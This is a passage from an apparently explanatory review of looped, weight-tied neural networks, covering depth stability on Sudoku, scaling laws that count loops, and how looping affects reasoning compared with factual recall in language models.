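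Recall doesn't always prevent overthinking either. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), the small two-layer network from the Sudoku experiments, receives the puzzle again as input at each step. But in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026), its accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. Its state settled briefly after it solved a puzzle, then began to change again. Over the next 36 rounds of updates, it lost 19.7% of its solutions.

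Li and colleagues attribute this to the way ordinary loops pass on their state. Each loop replaces the old state with the block's latest output, so one bad output can wipe out earlier progress. Their model, InfiLoop, only moves part of the way towards the new output:

$$h_t = (1-\gamma_t)\,h_{t-1} + \gamma_t z_t, \qquad \gamma_t = \frac{e_t}{D_t}, \qquad D_t = e_t + \beta D_{t-1}$$

Here z_t is the block's latest output and h_t is the state that goes into the next loop. An ordinary loop has γ_t = 1. The score e_t is learned for each new output, and D_t is the sum of all scores so far, with older scores discounted at a rate set by β, which is between 0 and 1. An output changes the state more when its score is high relative to earlier ones. The method adds 513 parameters for each of the model's two nested loops, and its memory use doesn't grow with the number of loops.

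If all outputs had equal scores, γ would settle at 1 − β, which is 0.56 in the trained model. Before the model solved the puzzle, γ averaged about 0.40. It jumped to 0.91 on the update that solved the puzzle and returned to 0.56 within six more updates. The scorer was trained without labels for which outputs were correct. All the puzzles that InfiLoop solved were still solved 36 rounds later. A version with equal scores, which only averages the outputs, reached 84.1% instead of 90.9%, so most of the benefit comes from averaging and a smaller part from the scores.

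InfiLoop trained with 504 layers per puzzle. At test time, its accuracy kept rising well past that depth:

| Layers at test time | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 936 | 86.5 |
| 1,872 | 90.9 |
| 3,744 | 92.4 |
| 24,960 | 92.74 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the model keeps improving beyond 20,000 steps. They count each layer as a step, and the block has two layers, so 24,960 steps are 12,480 passes through it. The last row uses almost seven times as much compute as the one above it and adds about 0.3 points, so very long runs solve few additional puzzles. The useful result is that the model can run almost 50 times deeper than in training without getting worse.

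The size of InfiLoop's advantage over TRM is uncertain. In the same depth test, TRM's score fell to 58.1% at 1,872 layers but reached 83.65% at 24,960, and these results are hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues also report 97.9% for InfiLoop on Sudoku-Extreme in their main comparison, well above any score in their depth test. Davis and colleagues' smaller looped model scored even higher, with the help of an outer search.

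Other recent work aims for stable loops by different means. The model in *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) also takes partial steps towards each new output, and it stops once its state has almost stopped changing. With a limit of 35,000 steps, it solved 95.11% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. *DART* (2026) keeps the recurrent architecture and changes the training. It attributes much of the difficulty of generalising to harder problems to the severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions.

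### Learning an iterative solver for regression

The clearest theoretical case for reuse is in-context linear regression, where the network has to infer a linear rule from examples. Gradient descent can do this by repeating one update, which suits a looped model.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, trained a single looped layer with 0.79 million parameters and an untied 12-layer transformer with 9.48 million. With 12 loops, the looped layer did worse than the untied model, but it matched it with more loops, and they settled on 20. Tying therefore needed a twelfth of the parameters but more compute.

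Yang and colleagues also found that the looped model has to receive the input again at every loop. Otherwise, its error grew rapidly when it ran for more loops than it had in training. When the input was repeated and training used enough loops, the error settled and stayed low.

The looped model did better than the untied model when the true rule depended on only a few of the inputs. With 40 examples, its error was 0.0006, compared with 0.0017 for the untied model. Yang and colleagues suspect that the looped model is biased towards simpler solutions, which helps on such problems. It also needed fewer distinct training problems, which they attribute to its having fewer parameters.

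Gatmiry and co-workers also prove, in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent...* (2024), that training finds the iterative solution for a simplified transformer with linear attention: the trained block converges to a step of gradient descent. Their experiments with ten-dimensional inputs confirmed this, although convergence was slower with more loops. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this work, the learned block carries out exactly as many gradient steps as there are loops, and its step approaches the ideal one as the number of examples grows.

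Looped models can also be more robust when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Recall that if the inputs have the same scale s in every direction, a layer with step size a multiplies the remaining error by 1 − as. Suppose that all training problems have s = 1 or s = 8. An untied ten-layer network can give five layers a step size of 1 and the other five a step size of 1/8. The remaining error is then multiplied by

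$$\left[(1-s)\left(1-\tfrac{s}{8}\right)\right]^5$$

which is zero at both training scales. At s = 4.5, however, this factor is about 8.4 in size, so the network makes the error eight times larger, even though its training loss is perfect.

A looped model uses the same step size in every loop. With a = 2/9, ten loops leave 8% of the initial error at s = 1 and s = 8, and less at every scale in between. The looped model fits the training problems less well than the untied network but works across the whole range.

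Gatmiry and colleagues proved more generally that, for some training distributions, an untied model can have the lowest possible training loss and still have a test error that grows exponentially with depth, even if the test inputs differ only slightly from the training inputs. They also proved that the best looped model stays accurate for almost any distribution of scales within the training range, as long as the training problems include enough scales near the top of that range.

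The theorem for untied models shows that such a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it. Other untied solutions, such as the one with Chebyshev step sizes, work across the whole range. In experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues, though, untied models lost more accuracy than looped ones as the test scales moved away from the training scales. The gap was largest when training covered only a few scales.

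This robustness doesn't extend beyond the training range. When Yang and colleagues made the inputs three times larger than in training, the looped model did worse than the untied one. This may be because, in the simplified model, tripling the inputs multiplies s by nine. A step size that removes all the error at the original scale then gives a factor of 1 − 9 = −8, so every loop makes the error eight times larger. Yang and colleagues conclude that their model learned an algorithm that works only on the kind of input it was trained on.

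Gatmiry and colleagues also proved that if an untied model of this simplified kind gets more accurate with every layer, whatever the scales of the inputs, then all its layers must have the same weights. A looped model improves steadily once it has run enough loops. This makes it easier to stop early on simple problems, because the intermediate answers are useful.

Something similar happens when models recall memorised facts. Massoli and colleagues measured how much of the final readable information was present at each depth. Looped models reached half of it after 23% to 65% of their depth, depending on the model and the number of facts. Untied models of the same depth and width needed 81% to 88%, and narrower untied models with the same number of parameters as the looped ones needed 93% to 99%. On this task, tying therefore made the facts readable earlier but mostly didn't change how many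 the model could recall. The timing also depends on the training method. When Massoli and colleagues applied the training loss after every loop, with a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop.

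## How many parameters is one extra loop worth in a language model?

An extra pass through a block of layers lowers a language model's loss, but by much less than a new block would. Schwethelm and colleagues measured the difference by training 116 small language models. Every model ran 20 layers per token, with two in the prelude and two in the coda. The 16 in between were either all different and run once, or a block of 8, 4 or 2 layers looped 2, 4 or 8 times, respectively.

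At a given width, all four designs take nearly the same compute per token to train. Schwethelm and colleagues set six compute budgets, the largest almost 50 times the smallest, and tried several widths at each to compare the designs at their best widths. A wider model takes more compute per token, so it trains on less text for the same budget.

### A scaling law that counts loops

Developers often predict a language model's validation loss L from its parameter count N and its number of training tokens D, using the "Chinchilla" scaling law:

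$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. This law has no place for loops, so it gives a looped model the same predicted loss however often the block runs. Schwethelm and colleagues split the parameters into those that run once and those in the loop, and gave the second group a bonus that depends on the loop count r:

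$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{loop}}$$

This effective parameter count takes the place of N in the law, and the other terms stay as they were.

If φ = 1, a block looped four times counts as four different blocks, and the looped model matches an untied model of the same width and depth. If φ = 0, r^φ is 1 and extra loops add nothing.

The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53, and with this value the law explained 99.7% of the variation in loss. Fixing φ at 0, which treats extra loops as worthless, explained 98.6%, while fixing it at 1, which treats them as new layers, explained 95.5%. The estimate rose only slightly with scale, from 0.44 in the three smaller budgets to 0.49 in the three larger ones.

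### What four loops buy

An untied 20-layer model with 1 billion parameters has 50 million per layer. A four-loop model of the same width stores eight layers, or about 410 million parameters, including a small component that feeds the input back in at each loop.

Four of the eight layers run once, so their 200 million parameters count once. The other four run four times each, so their 200 million parameters count 4^0.46 ≈ 1.89 times, or 378 million. The total is about 580 million, so the looped model should reach the same loss as an untied model of that size trained on the same text. But it runs 20 full-width layers, so it takes as much compute to train as the 1-billion-parameter model, or about 1.7 times as much as the 580-million-parameter model.

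Each extra loop adds less than the one before. In this example, the second loop adds the equivalent of 75 million parameters, the third 56 million and the fourth 47 million. A new untied block would add 200 million, so the three extra loops average 30% of a block. Schwethelm and colleagues describe a recurrence as worth roughly half a block, but their average includes the first pass, which counts as a full block by definition.

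The loss gaps at equal compute follow the same order. The table compares each looped design with the untied one, both at their best width for the budget.

| Loops | Stored layers | Parameters at equal width | Extra loss at equal compute (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (untied) | 20 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 12 | 61% | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 41% | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 8 | 6 | 31% | 0.09 to 0.12 |

A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss, and a gap of 0.05 nats means about 5% higher perplexity. The gap shrank a little as budgets grew and then levelled off, and no looped design overtook the untied one at any budget. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained a much larger pair of models on 47 billion tokens each, using about 20 times the compute of the largest of those budgets. The four-loop model was still 0.061 nats behind.

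### Changing the value of a loop

The exponent φ describes one design trained one way. Schwethelm and colleagues tried two changes that each lowered the loss of looped models, but one raised φ and the other lowered it.

| Training method | φ | Value of 2 loops, in blocks | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated backpropagation | 0.38 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 2.20 |
| Standard | 0.46 | 1.38 | 1.89 | 2.60 |
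| Hyperconnections | 0.65 | 1.57 | 2.46 | 3.86 |

Training normally works backwards through all the loops to calculate how each weight should change. Truncated backpropagation does this only for the last half of the loops, which saves about 30% of the training compute. The saved compute allowed training on about 1.3 times as much text, which lowered the loss even though each loop became less useful. The scaling law fitted worst with two loops, where only the second receives a direct training signal.

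Schwethelm and colleagues advise against methods that lower φ substantially. Such methods favour wider models, which cost more to run, and the same loss is then easier to reach with fewer, better loops. That advice suits a developer who expects to serve a model to many users, but someone whose main expense is training might reasonably choose the lower loss.

Hyperconnections carry two parallel copies of the state between loops and mix them with learned weights at each loop. This adds 32 parameters for four loops. With hyperconnections, the two-loop model matched or beat the untied model at some budgets. But hyperconnections were also designed for ordinary transformers, and the untied baseline didn't use them, so some of the gain may not come from looping.

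How much weight sharing hurts performance also depends on which parts of a layer the network shares. *Tying the Loop* (Jaggi, 2026) found that in mixture-of-experts models, sharing the experts (the feed-forward networks) across layers hurt performance little, while sharing attention as well hurt it much more. In ALBERT, by contrast, attention was the part that could be shared without harm.

### Keeping the parameters and adding depth

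In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) increased depth without adding stored parameters. Their looped model, also called Parcae, has the same layers as an untied transformer but runs the middle third eight times. They trained both kinds on the same text.

| Parameters | Perplexity, untied | Perplexity, looped | Core score, untied | Core score, looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 13.00 | 14.04 |
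| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 17.46 | 20.00 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 22.42 | 25.07 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.95 | 11.42 | 25.45 | 28.44 |

Core is a combined score on standard language benchmarks, where higher is better. The looped model scored higher at every size. With 770 million parameters, it almost reached the Core score of the 1.3-billion-parameter untied model. The claim that it matches a model "up to twice the size" is based on this result, though the actual ratio is 1.7. In perplexity, it closed only about half the gap between the untied models of those two sizes.

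Much of the work went into making long loops trainable. Each loop multiplies the old state by a set of factors before adding new results:

$$h_{t+1} = \bar{A}\,h_t + \bar{B}\,e + \bar{R}(h_t, e)$$

Here e is the prelude's output, R̄ is what the layers contribute, and Ā holds the factors. If training pushes the factors above 1, the state can grow with every loop until the loss diverges. In Parcae, Prairie and colleagues gave each entry of the state its own factor, the exponential of a negative number, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Parcae trained at all five learning rates they tried, while an earlier looped design diverged at four of them.

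### Why the two results agree

The gains at fixed size are about what φ predicts. Two thirds of Parcae's layers run once and a third run eight times. Prairie and colleagues used truncated backpropagation, for which φ was 0.38, so the effective parameter count should be ⅔ + ⅓ × 8^0.38 ≈ 1.4 times the stored count. Based on interpolation between the untied perplexities in the table, the looped models with 140, 370 and 770 million parameters perform like untied models about 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3 times their size. This is only a rough check, because φ comes from 20-layer models with a different share of looped layers.

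The looped models need more compute to achieve this gain. Running a third of the layers eight times multiplies the compute for a forward pass by about 3.3. The 770-million-parameter looped model therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as an untied model with 2.6 billion parameters, or twice as much as the 1.3-billion-parameter model it nearly matches.

Schwethelm and colleagues compared a looped model with an untied model that had the same depth and compute but more parameters, and the untied model performed better. Prairie and colleagues matched the parameter counts instead and gave the looped model more compute, which put the looped model ahead. Schwethelm and colleagues point out that this second set-up changes weight sharing, depth and compute together, so its scaling exponents can't separate their effects.

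Another experiment by Prairie and colleagues shows both effects at once. They trained models on fixed compute budgets, so that a model with more loops had to see less text. With a budget of 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the scores were:

| Parameters | Mean loops in training | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 1 | 15.0 |
| 140 million | 10 | 16.2 |
| 370 million | 1 | 18.1 |
| 370 million | 6 | 18.1 |

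A developer limited to 140 million parameters should use loops, which raise the score by 1.2 points without extra training compute. A developer with enough memory for 370 million parameters gains 3.1 points by using the same compute to train a larger model without loops.

Looping helps here because the small untied model has already gained most of what it can from more text. At this budget it trains on roughly 76 billion tokens, more than 500 per parameter. At the smallest budget, 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the untied 140-million-parameter model scored 7.9 and the looped one 7.6. The scores are noisy (the looped model's fell from 11.2 to 10.5 when the budget doubled from 4 × 10¹⁸ to 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs), but the looped model was ahead at the two largest budgets.

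Prairie and colleagues fitted curves to these runs and found that the best loop count grows roughly as the 0.4 power of the budget and the best number of tokens as the 0.78 power. When the budget doubles, the best split therefore uses about 30% more loops and 70% more tokens.

The language models trained with a random number of loops, and when they ran for more loops after training, their loss stopped improving near the average of that number. Small looped networks on prefix sums and mazes, however, kept improving far beyond their training depth.

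### Exchanging text for loops

Alabdulmohsin and Zhai (2025), in *Recursive Inference Scaling*, also fixed both the parameters and the training compute. They compared 59 models, mostly with different patterns of repetition. The best pattern, which they call RINS, loops the first half of the network and then runs the second half once. Looping the first half twice takes 1.5 times as much compute per token, so the looped model trains on a third less text than the untied one.

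The untied model led early in training, then flattened out, and the looped models passed it. The best number of loops rose with the training budget, and smaller models gained more from looping. At 600 million parameters, with the compute an untied model would need to train on 500 billion tokens, RINS raised the score on HellaSwag from 46.0% to 50.2%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to short passages. Scores on five other common-sense benchmarks rose by 0.7 to 6.4 points.

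This is again a small model with more than 800 tokens per parameter, where extra text helps little. The untied model also takes less compute to run after training. Le and colleagues compare this result with the loss that Schwethelm's group found at equal depth and conclude that gains from sharing weights at a fixed parameter count may not hold at a fixed depth.

One version of RINS skips each extra loop at random during training. It has a small output layer for each loop count, and these layers add less than 1% to the parameters. When the model skipped 80% of the extra loops in training and ran none at test time, it still did better than an untied model with equal parameters, training compute, test-time compute and test-time depth. The advantage must therefore come from training, as it did when ARC Prize trained a puzzle solver with many rounds and tested it with one. Alabdulmohsin and Zhai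 suspect that the cause is a better inductive bias, but they don't test that explanation.

They attribute the success of RINS to similar patterns recurring in language at the scale of words, sentences and whole texts. As evidence, they report that looping gave no advantage on supervised image classification.

### Images and language at equal depth

Results from other image tasks make that explanation doubtful. *Loo-P beyond Language* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and untied models of equal depth and compute on language and three vision tasks. All the looped models ran their shared block four times.

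| Task | Parameters, untied | Parameters, looped | Measure | Untied | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 191 million | 106 million | Validation loss (lower is better) | 2.532 | 2.568 |
| 3D reconstruction from photos | 246 million | 161 million | Camera-pose accuracy (%) | 74.6 | 77.7 |
| Images from a class label | 797 million | 511 million | FID (lower is better) | 2.26 | 2.75 |
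| Images from a text prompt | 473 million | 260 million | GenEval (%) | 85.3 | 85.8 |

FID measures how far the generated images differ statistically from real ones, and GenEval tests whether images match their prompts.

The language models have the same layout as Schwethelm's four-loop design, with two layers before the loop, four in it and two after. An ordinary looped model was 0.082 nats worse than the untied one, close to the gap of 0.05 to 0.08 nats that Schwethelm's group measured. The Loo-P recipe cut the gap to 0.036 nats.

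Loo-P changes how much each part of the block adds to the state. In the language model, it gives attention updates twice the weight of feed-forward updates and early loops more weight than late ones, with multipliers of 1.46, 1.19, 0.81 and 0.54. It also shrinks all updates in proportion to the loop count, so that adding loops doesn't change their total weight. None of these changes adds parameters. The comparisons don't include an untied model with the same rebalancing of attention and feed-forward updates, so part of the gain may not depend on looping.

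Looping clearly helped on 3D reconstruction. Even the ordinary looped model reached 77.5%, and eight loops reached 79.2% with the same parameters but 1.5 times the compute. The results for image generation are less clear. Xu and colleagues describe the class-label model as comparable to the untied one, but its FID is 22% worse, and it made up the difference only with eight loops and 1.4 times the compute. The text-prompt model followed prompts slightly better than the untied model with 45% fewer parameters, but its FID was also worse, at 27.6 against 26.3.

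Xu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights works when successive stages can repeat the same refinement, as when a model gradually improves its estimate of a 3D scene. Language may need a different transformation at each depth. They note that the architectures, data and training objectives differ between the tasks, so their comparison can't identify the cause.

The failure on image classification is consistent with these gains, because each loop there reduced the number of images the model trained on. In the Loo-P experiments, looped and untied models trained on the same number of images, and the loops replaced stored layers. The two studies also used different vision tasks, and neither supports a general rule about images.

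### When there is no more text

Training on more text instead of adding loops makes sense only if more text is available. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) studied models with plenty of compute but only 10 or 100 million words of training text. They compared a looped model, which applies a single layer 16 or 24 times, with the best of several sizes of untied 12-layer model. They then trained the untied models for more epochs (passes over the text) to use a similar amount of compute.

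| Words of text | Model | Parameters | Epochs | Training FLOPs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Untied | 29 million | 10 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 45.1 |
| 10 million | Untied | 29 million | 146 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 41.5 |
| 10 million | Looped 1⊗16 | 28 million | 10 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 45.8 |
| 100 million | Untied | 1.22 billion | 10 | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 63.5 |
| 100 million | Untied | 1.22 billion | 50 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 56.7 |
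| 100 million | Looped 1⊗24 | 404 million | 10 | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 63.9 |

The score averages three tests, which cover grammar, knowledge about everyday concepts and predicting the last word of a passage. More epochs made the untied models worse, which Gülbahar and colleagues attribute to overfitting, and making these models larger stopped helping beyond a certain size. Looping used the extra compute without the same damage, though in a test of 4 to 32 loops on the smaller text, the average score peaked at 16.

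The first comparison on 10 million words is close to the fully matched baseline. The two models store almost the same number of parameters and have similar depths, but the looped one runs a single wide layer 16 times, while the untied one has 12 narrow layers. The looped model's advantage of 0.7 points is small for about 15 times the compute. On the concept test, both models scored around 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

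The long untied runs are also a weak test of what an untied model can do with more compute. Gülbahar and colleagues mention earlier work that controlled overfitting with ensembles of separately trained models and much stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but their comparison includes neither.

When trained on 100 million words, the looped model scored 0.5 points higher on average than the best untied model, with a third of the parameters. A smaller looped model, with 124 million parameters, scored 80.1% on grammar, compared with 79.7% for the 1.22-billion-parameter untied model. It scored lower on the concept test, at 58.7% compared with 60.7%. Gülbahar and colleagues suggest that this test depends more on what a model has memorised from its training text.

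## Does looping improve reasoning more than stored knowledge?

To explain results like Gülbahar and colleagues', several groups have argued that extra loops help a model combine information, while the number of facts it can store depends on its parameters. If so, a single measure such as validation loss mixes two different effects.

### One billion parameters, looped and unlooped

Saunshi and colleagues trained an untied 24-layer language model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They also trained looped models of the same width and effective depth, each with its equal-parameter shallow baseline. They then tested the models on 19 tasks in four groups:

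- closed-book questions (four tasks), which the model has to answer from memory,
- open-book questions (five tasks), where a passage in the prompt contains the answer,
- maths word problems (six tasks),
- reasoning primitives (four tasks), which are short chains of variable assignments such as a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?

| Model | Stored layers | Effective depth | Perplexity | Closed-book (%) | Open-book (%) | Maths (%) | Primitives (%) |
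|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | 12 | 12 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| Looped 12⊗2 | 12 | 24 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| Looped in the middle only | 12 | 24 | 7.81 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| Looped 4⊗6 | 4 | 24 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| Untied | 24 | 24 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

The 12⊗2 model is worse than the 24-layer model at predicting text and recalling facts, but better at maths and the primitives, with half the parameters. To compare task groups, Saunshi and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the two untied models the looped model closes:

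$$\%\,\text{Gap} = \frac{\text{looped} - \text{shallow untied}}{\text{deep untied} - \text{shallow untied}}$$

A score of 0% means that depth without new parameters gives no benefit, and 100% means that it is as good as depth with new parameters. The 12⊗2 model scores 34% on perplexity, 37% on closed-book questions, 56% on open-book questions, 282% on maths and 131% on the primitives.

The 282% is misleading because it divides the looped model's 7.6-point gain on maths by a small number, the 2.6 points gained by going from 12 to 24 untied layers. On maths, only 12⊗2 clearly beat the 24-layer model. The 6⊗4 model roughly matched it, and 8⊗3 and 4⊗6 fell short. The result for the primitives is more robust, since every looped design beat the 24-layer model on them, including one with a sixth as many layers.

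The split between reasoning and knowledge also depends on where the loop is. The model in the third row of the table has four untied layers, then a four-layer block that runs four times, then four more untied layers. With half the parameters of the 24-layer model, it almost matched that model on closed-book questions, but it lost most of the 12⊗2 model's advantage on maths.

### Comparing models at the same loss

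A model that predicts text better usually does better on other tasks too, so Saunshi and colleagues also compared models at equal loss. From step 120,000 of training, they tested each model every 20,000 steps, plotted its score against its log perplexity and fitted a straight line. If the looped model's line is higher, the looped model scores better than an untied model that predicts text equally well.

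On closed-book questions, the lines for the looped and untied models nearly coincided, so a model's loss predicted well how many facts it could recall. On open-book questions and maths, the looped model's line was higher at every block size, and on the primitives it was much higher.

These plots compare a looped model with an untied one that has the same number of stored layers, such as 12⊗2 with a 12-layer model. The looped model is twice as deep, so its better reasoning at the same loss may come from depth rather than repetition. A more direct comparison varied depth from 4 to 48 layers, either by looping a four-layer block or by adding new layers. Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of depth. On the primitives, depth from looping had 1.19 times the effect of depth from new layers, and this ratio was lower on tasks that need less reasoning.

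### How many facts fit into the weights

Language benchmarks can't separate storing a fact from using it. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced the Ouro models, tests the two separately on synthetic data.

To measure storage, Ouro's developers generated biographies of invented people, with random birth dates, universities, employers and other details that total about 47.6 bits per person. They trained small transformers with 1 to 40 million parameters on 20,000 to 500,000 biographies, showing each one 1,000 times. They then used the models' prediction errors to calculate how many bits the weights had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or looped them four times. At that rate, a model with 10 million parameters can hold the details of roughly 420,000 people, not counting their names.

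The counting bound doesn't explain this result, because at 16-bit precision it allows eight times as much storage. Looping could have helped training fit more facts into the same weights, but looping a transformer four times did not. The figure of 2 bits per parameter depends on the architecture. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a different family of architectures stored about 40% more bits per parameter than transformers on the same kind of task.

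### Using the facts that are there

To test reasoning, Ouro's developers used nested arithmetic modulo 23. For example, the input + * a b c means (a × b) + c, and the model has to give the answer directly. The rules of arithmetic take little storage, but the model has to work out the expression's structure and apply the rules in the right order. The table gives accuracy on expressions with 10, 16 and 24 operations. Guessing would score about 4%.

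| Model | Stored layers | 10 operations (%) | 16 operations (%) | 24 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | 2 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Looped 2⊗6 | 2 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| Untied | 3 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| Looped 3⊗4 | 3 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| Untied | 6 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| Looped 6⊗2 | 6 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| Untied | 12 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

On the longest expressions, the 3⊗4 model beats the untied 12-layer model by 57 points. The two have the same depth and compute, so the difference must come from training. Only the models that loop a short block have this advantage, and the 6⊗2 model does no better than the 12-layer model.

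Another task required the models to remember facts as well as combine them. They learned invented relationships such as "the instructor of A is B" and then answered questions that chain three of them. Models that looped six layers two or four times needed fewer example questions to learn the task than a model that ran six layers once. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so the model that looped four times used about four times as much compute as the one that didn't loop. The developers report that looped models also often needed fewer examples than untied models of equal compute. They suspect this is because an untied network has to learn the same procedure separately at several depths, while a looped one learns it once.

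### Why an untied network can fail to combine two facts

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific obstacle for untied networks. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a transformer finds John Lennon in its early layers and Yoko Ono in its later ones. If an untied network has stored the fact that Lennon married Ono only in its early layers, the later layers can't look it up. A looped network has the same facts available in every loop.

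The experiment used 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The models trained on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-step questions that used only 95% of the facts. The test questions combined pairs of facts from the other 5%, which the models had seen only individually.

An untied four-layer model failed completely on these questions, but looping the same four layers twice got some of them right. Training took about 7,000 epochs to converge with two loops and about 2,000 with four, which also took fewer hours. An untied eight-layer model, with the same depth and compute as the two-loop model and twice its parameters, never scored above zero, however long it trained.

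Kohli and colleagues then read out intermediate answers from each layer. On the test questions, the untied eight-layer model often found the entity that links the two facts but failed at the second step. This fits their explanation that an untied network could store every fact twice, once early and once late, but training doesn't push it to do so for facts that never appear as the second step of a question. Tying therefore makes better use of the stored facts, and in this setting it led to a capability that training never produced in the untied models.

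A second experiment tested longer chains. Models that looped four layers eight times were trained on chains of up to 12 facts, and with extra loops at test time they could follow chains of up to 19. Models trained with six loops reached 14. As with puzzles, too many loops made the answers worse. Feeding the input back in at every loop had helped convolutional networks on mazes, but it didn't prevent this.

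### Repetition without tying

If looping helps because it encourages a network to repeat a computation, a network might get the same benefit while keeping all its parameters. Saunshi and colleagues tested this by training the untied 24-layer model with an extra loss term, of strength λ, that rewards similarity between the weights of each block of k layers and those of the next block. At λ = 0 the model trains as usual, and as λ grows it approaches a fully tied model.

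| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book (%) | Open-book (%) | Maths (%) | Primitives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| k = 4, λ = 1 | 7.41 | 11.2 | 34.8 | 31.6 | 42.5 |
| k = 4, λ = 10 | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |
| k = 12, λ = 10 | 7.51 | 10.1 | 34.1 | 32.3 | 50.7 |

With blocks of four layers and λ = 10, the model's perplexity was unchanged, and it gained about 7 points on maths, 10 on the primitives and 1 on closed-book questions. So the benefit comes from a bias towards repetition rather than from having fewer parameters, and a model can get it without giving up stored facts. Unlike the equal-loss plots for looped models, this comparison also holds depth and compute per token fixed.

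The blocks ended up almost tied, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or more between their weights. (A similarity of 1 means that two sets of weights differ only in overall scale.) But two weight matrices of equal norm with a similarity of 0.98 still differ by about a fifth of that norm, which is enough to affect performance. The fully tied 4⊗6 model had a perplexity of 8.79, compared with 7.38 for the nearly tied one.

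Part of the gain may be luck, because the best row is one of five settings and the weaker setting lowered the score on the primitives by 5 points. However, all four models with λ = 10 beat the ordinary model, by at least 1.7 points on maths and 3.2 points on the primitives.

Depth growing is another way to encourage repetition. Training begins with a shallow network and adds depth in stages by duplicating layers in the middle. The copies start out identical, but they are free to diverge, so the final model is untied. Since the early stages have fewer layers, it also needs only about 80% of the usual pretraining compute. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compared this with looping in models based on designs with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, using 22 benchmarks. These are the results for the larger design, which has 24 layers:

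| Model | Stored layers | Loss | Closed-book (%) | Open-book (%) | Maths (%) | Primitives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | 12 | 2.01 | 17.3 | 25.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| Looped 12⊗2 | 12 | 2.07 | 15.3 | 25.6 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Looped in the middle only | 12 | 2.05 | 17.0 | 27.3 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
| Untied | 24 | 1.96 | 18.6 | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Untied, grown in depth | 24 | 1.96 | 19.1 | 29.8 | 18.2 | 48.0 |

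The grown model matched the ordinary 24-layer model in loss and slightly exceeded it on closed-book questions. It gained 13 points on the primitives and almost 5 on maths. At 360 million parameters, the same method gained only 1.5 points on the primitives, and an older version of the method lost 1.6.

Kapl and colleagues also found that grown and looped models work alike internally. In both, the late layers matter more to the final answer than in an ordinary model, and the contribution of attention rises and falls in a four-layer cycle that matches the size of the repeated block. When they ran the middle block of a grown model several times at test time, accuracy on some primitives as much as doubled, although the model had never looped in training.

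### Sharing only the experts

Most of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters are in its experts. Jaggi shared the experts across groups of four consecutive layers but let each layer keep its own attention and router, which chooses the experts. This reduced a model from 7.12 billion parameters to 3.50 billion. The tied model's loss was 2.825, compared with 2.820 for the untied model, and its average accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 47.4%.

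This need not contradict the finding that storage depends on parameter count. Both models trained on only 15.7 billion tokens, about two per parameter of the untied model, so the untied model had probably not filled its storage. The accuracy figure averages six multiple-choice tests, mostly of science and common sense, with no closed-book recall or multi-step maths. In smaller models, which trained on more tokens per parameter, sharing experts in groups of four raised the loss by 0.05 to 0.07.

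Jaggi also used the saved parameters to give the shared layers four times as many experts to choose from, which restored the original parameter count without changing depth or compute per token. Few other experiments match all three. On three architectures, loss was about 0.03 lower than in the untied model, while average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.4 points. Sharing therefore improved prediction at equal size, but we can't tell from these tests whether it helped reasoning or knowledge more.

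### Where the pattern weakens

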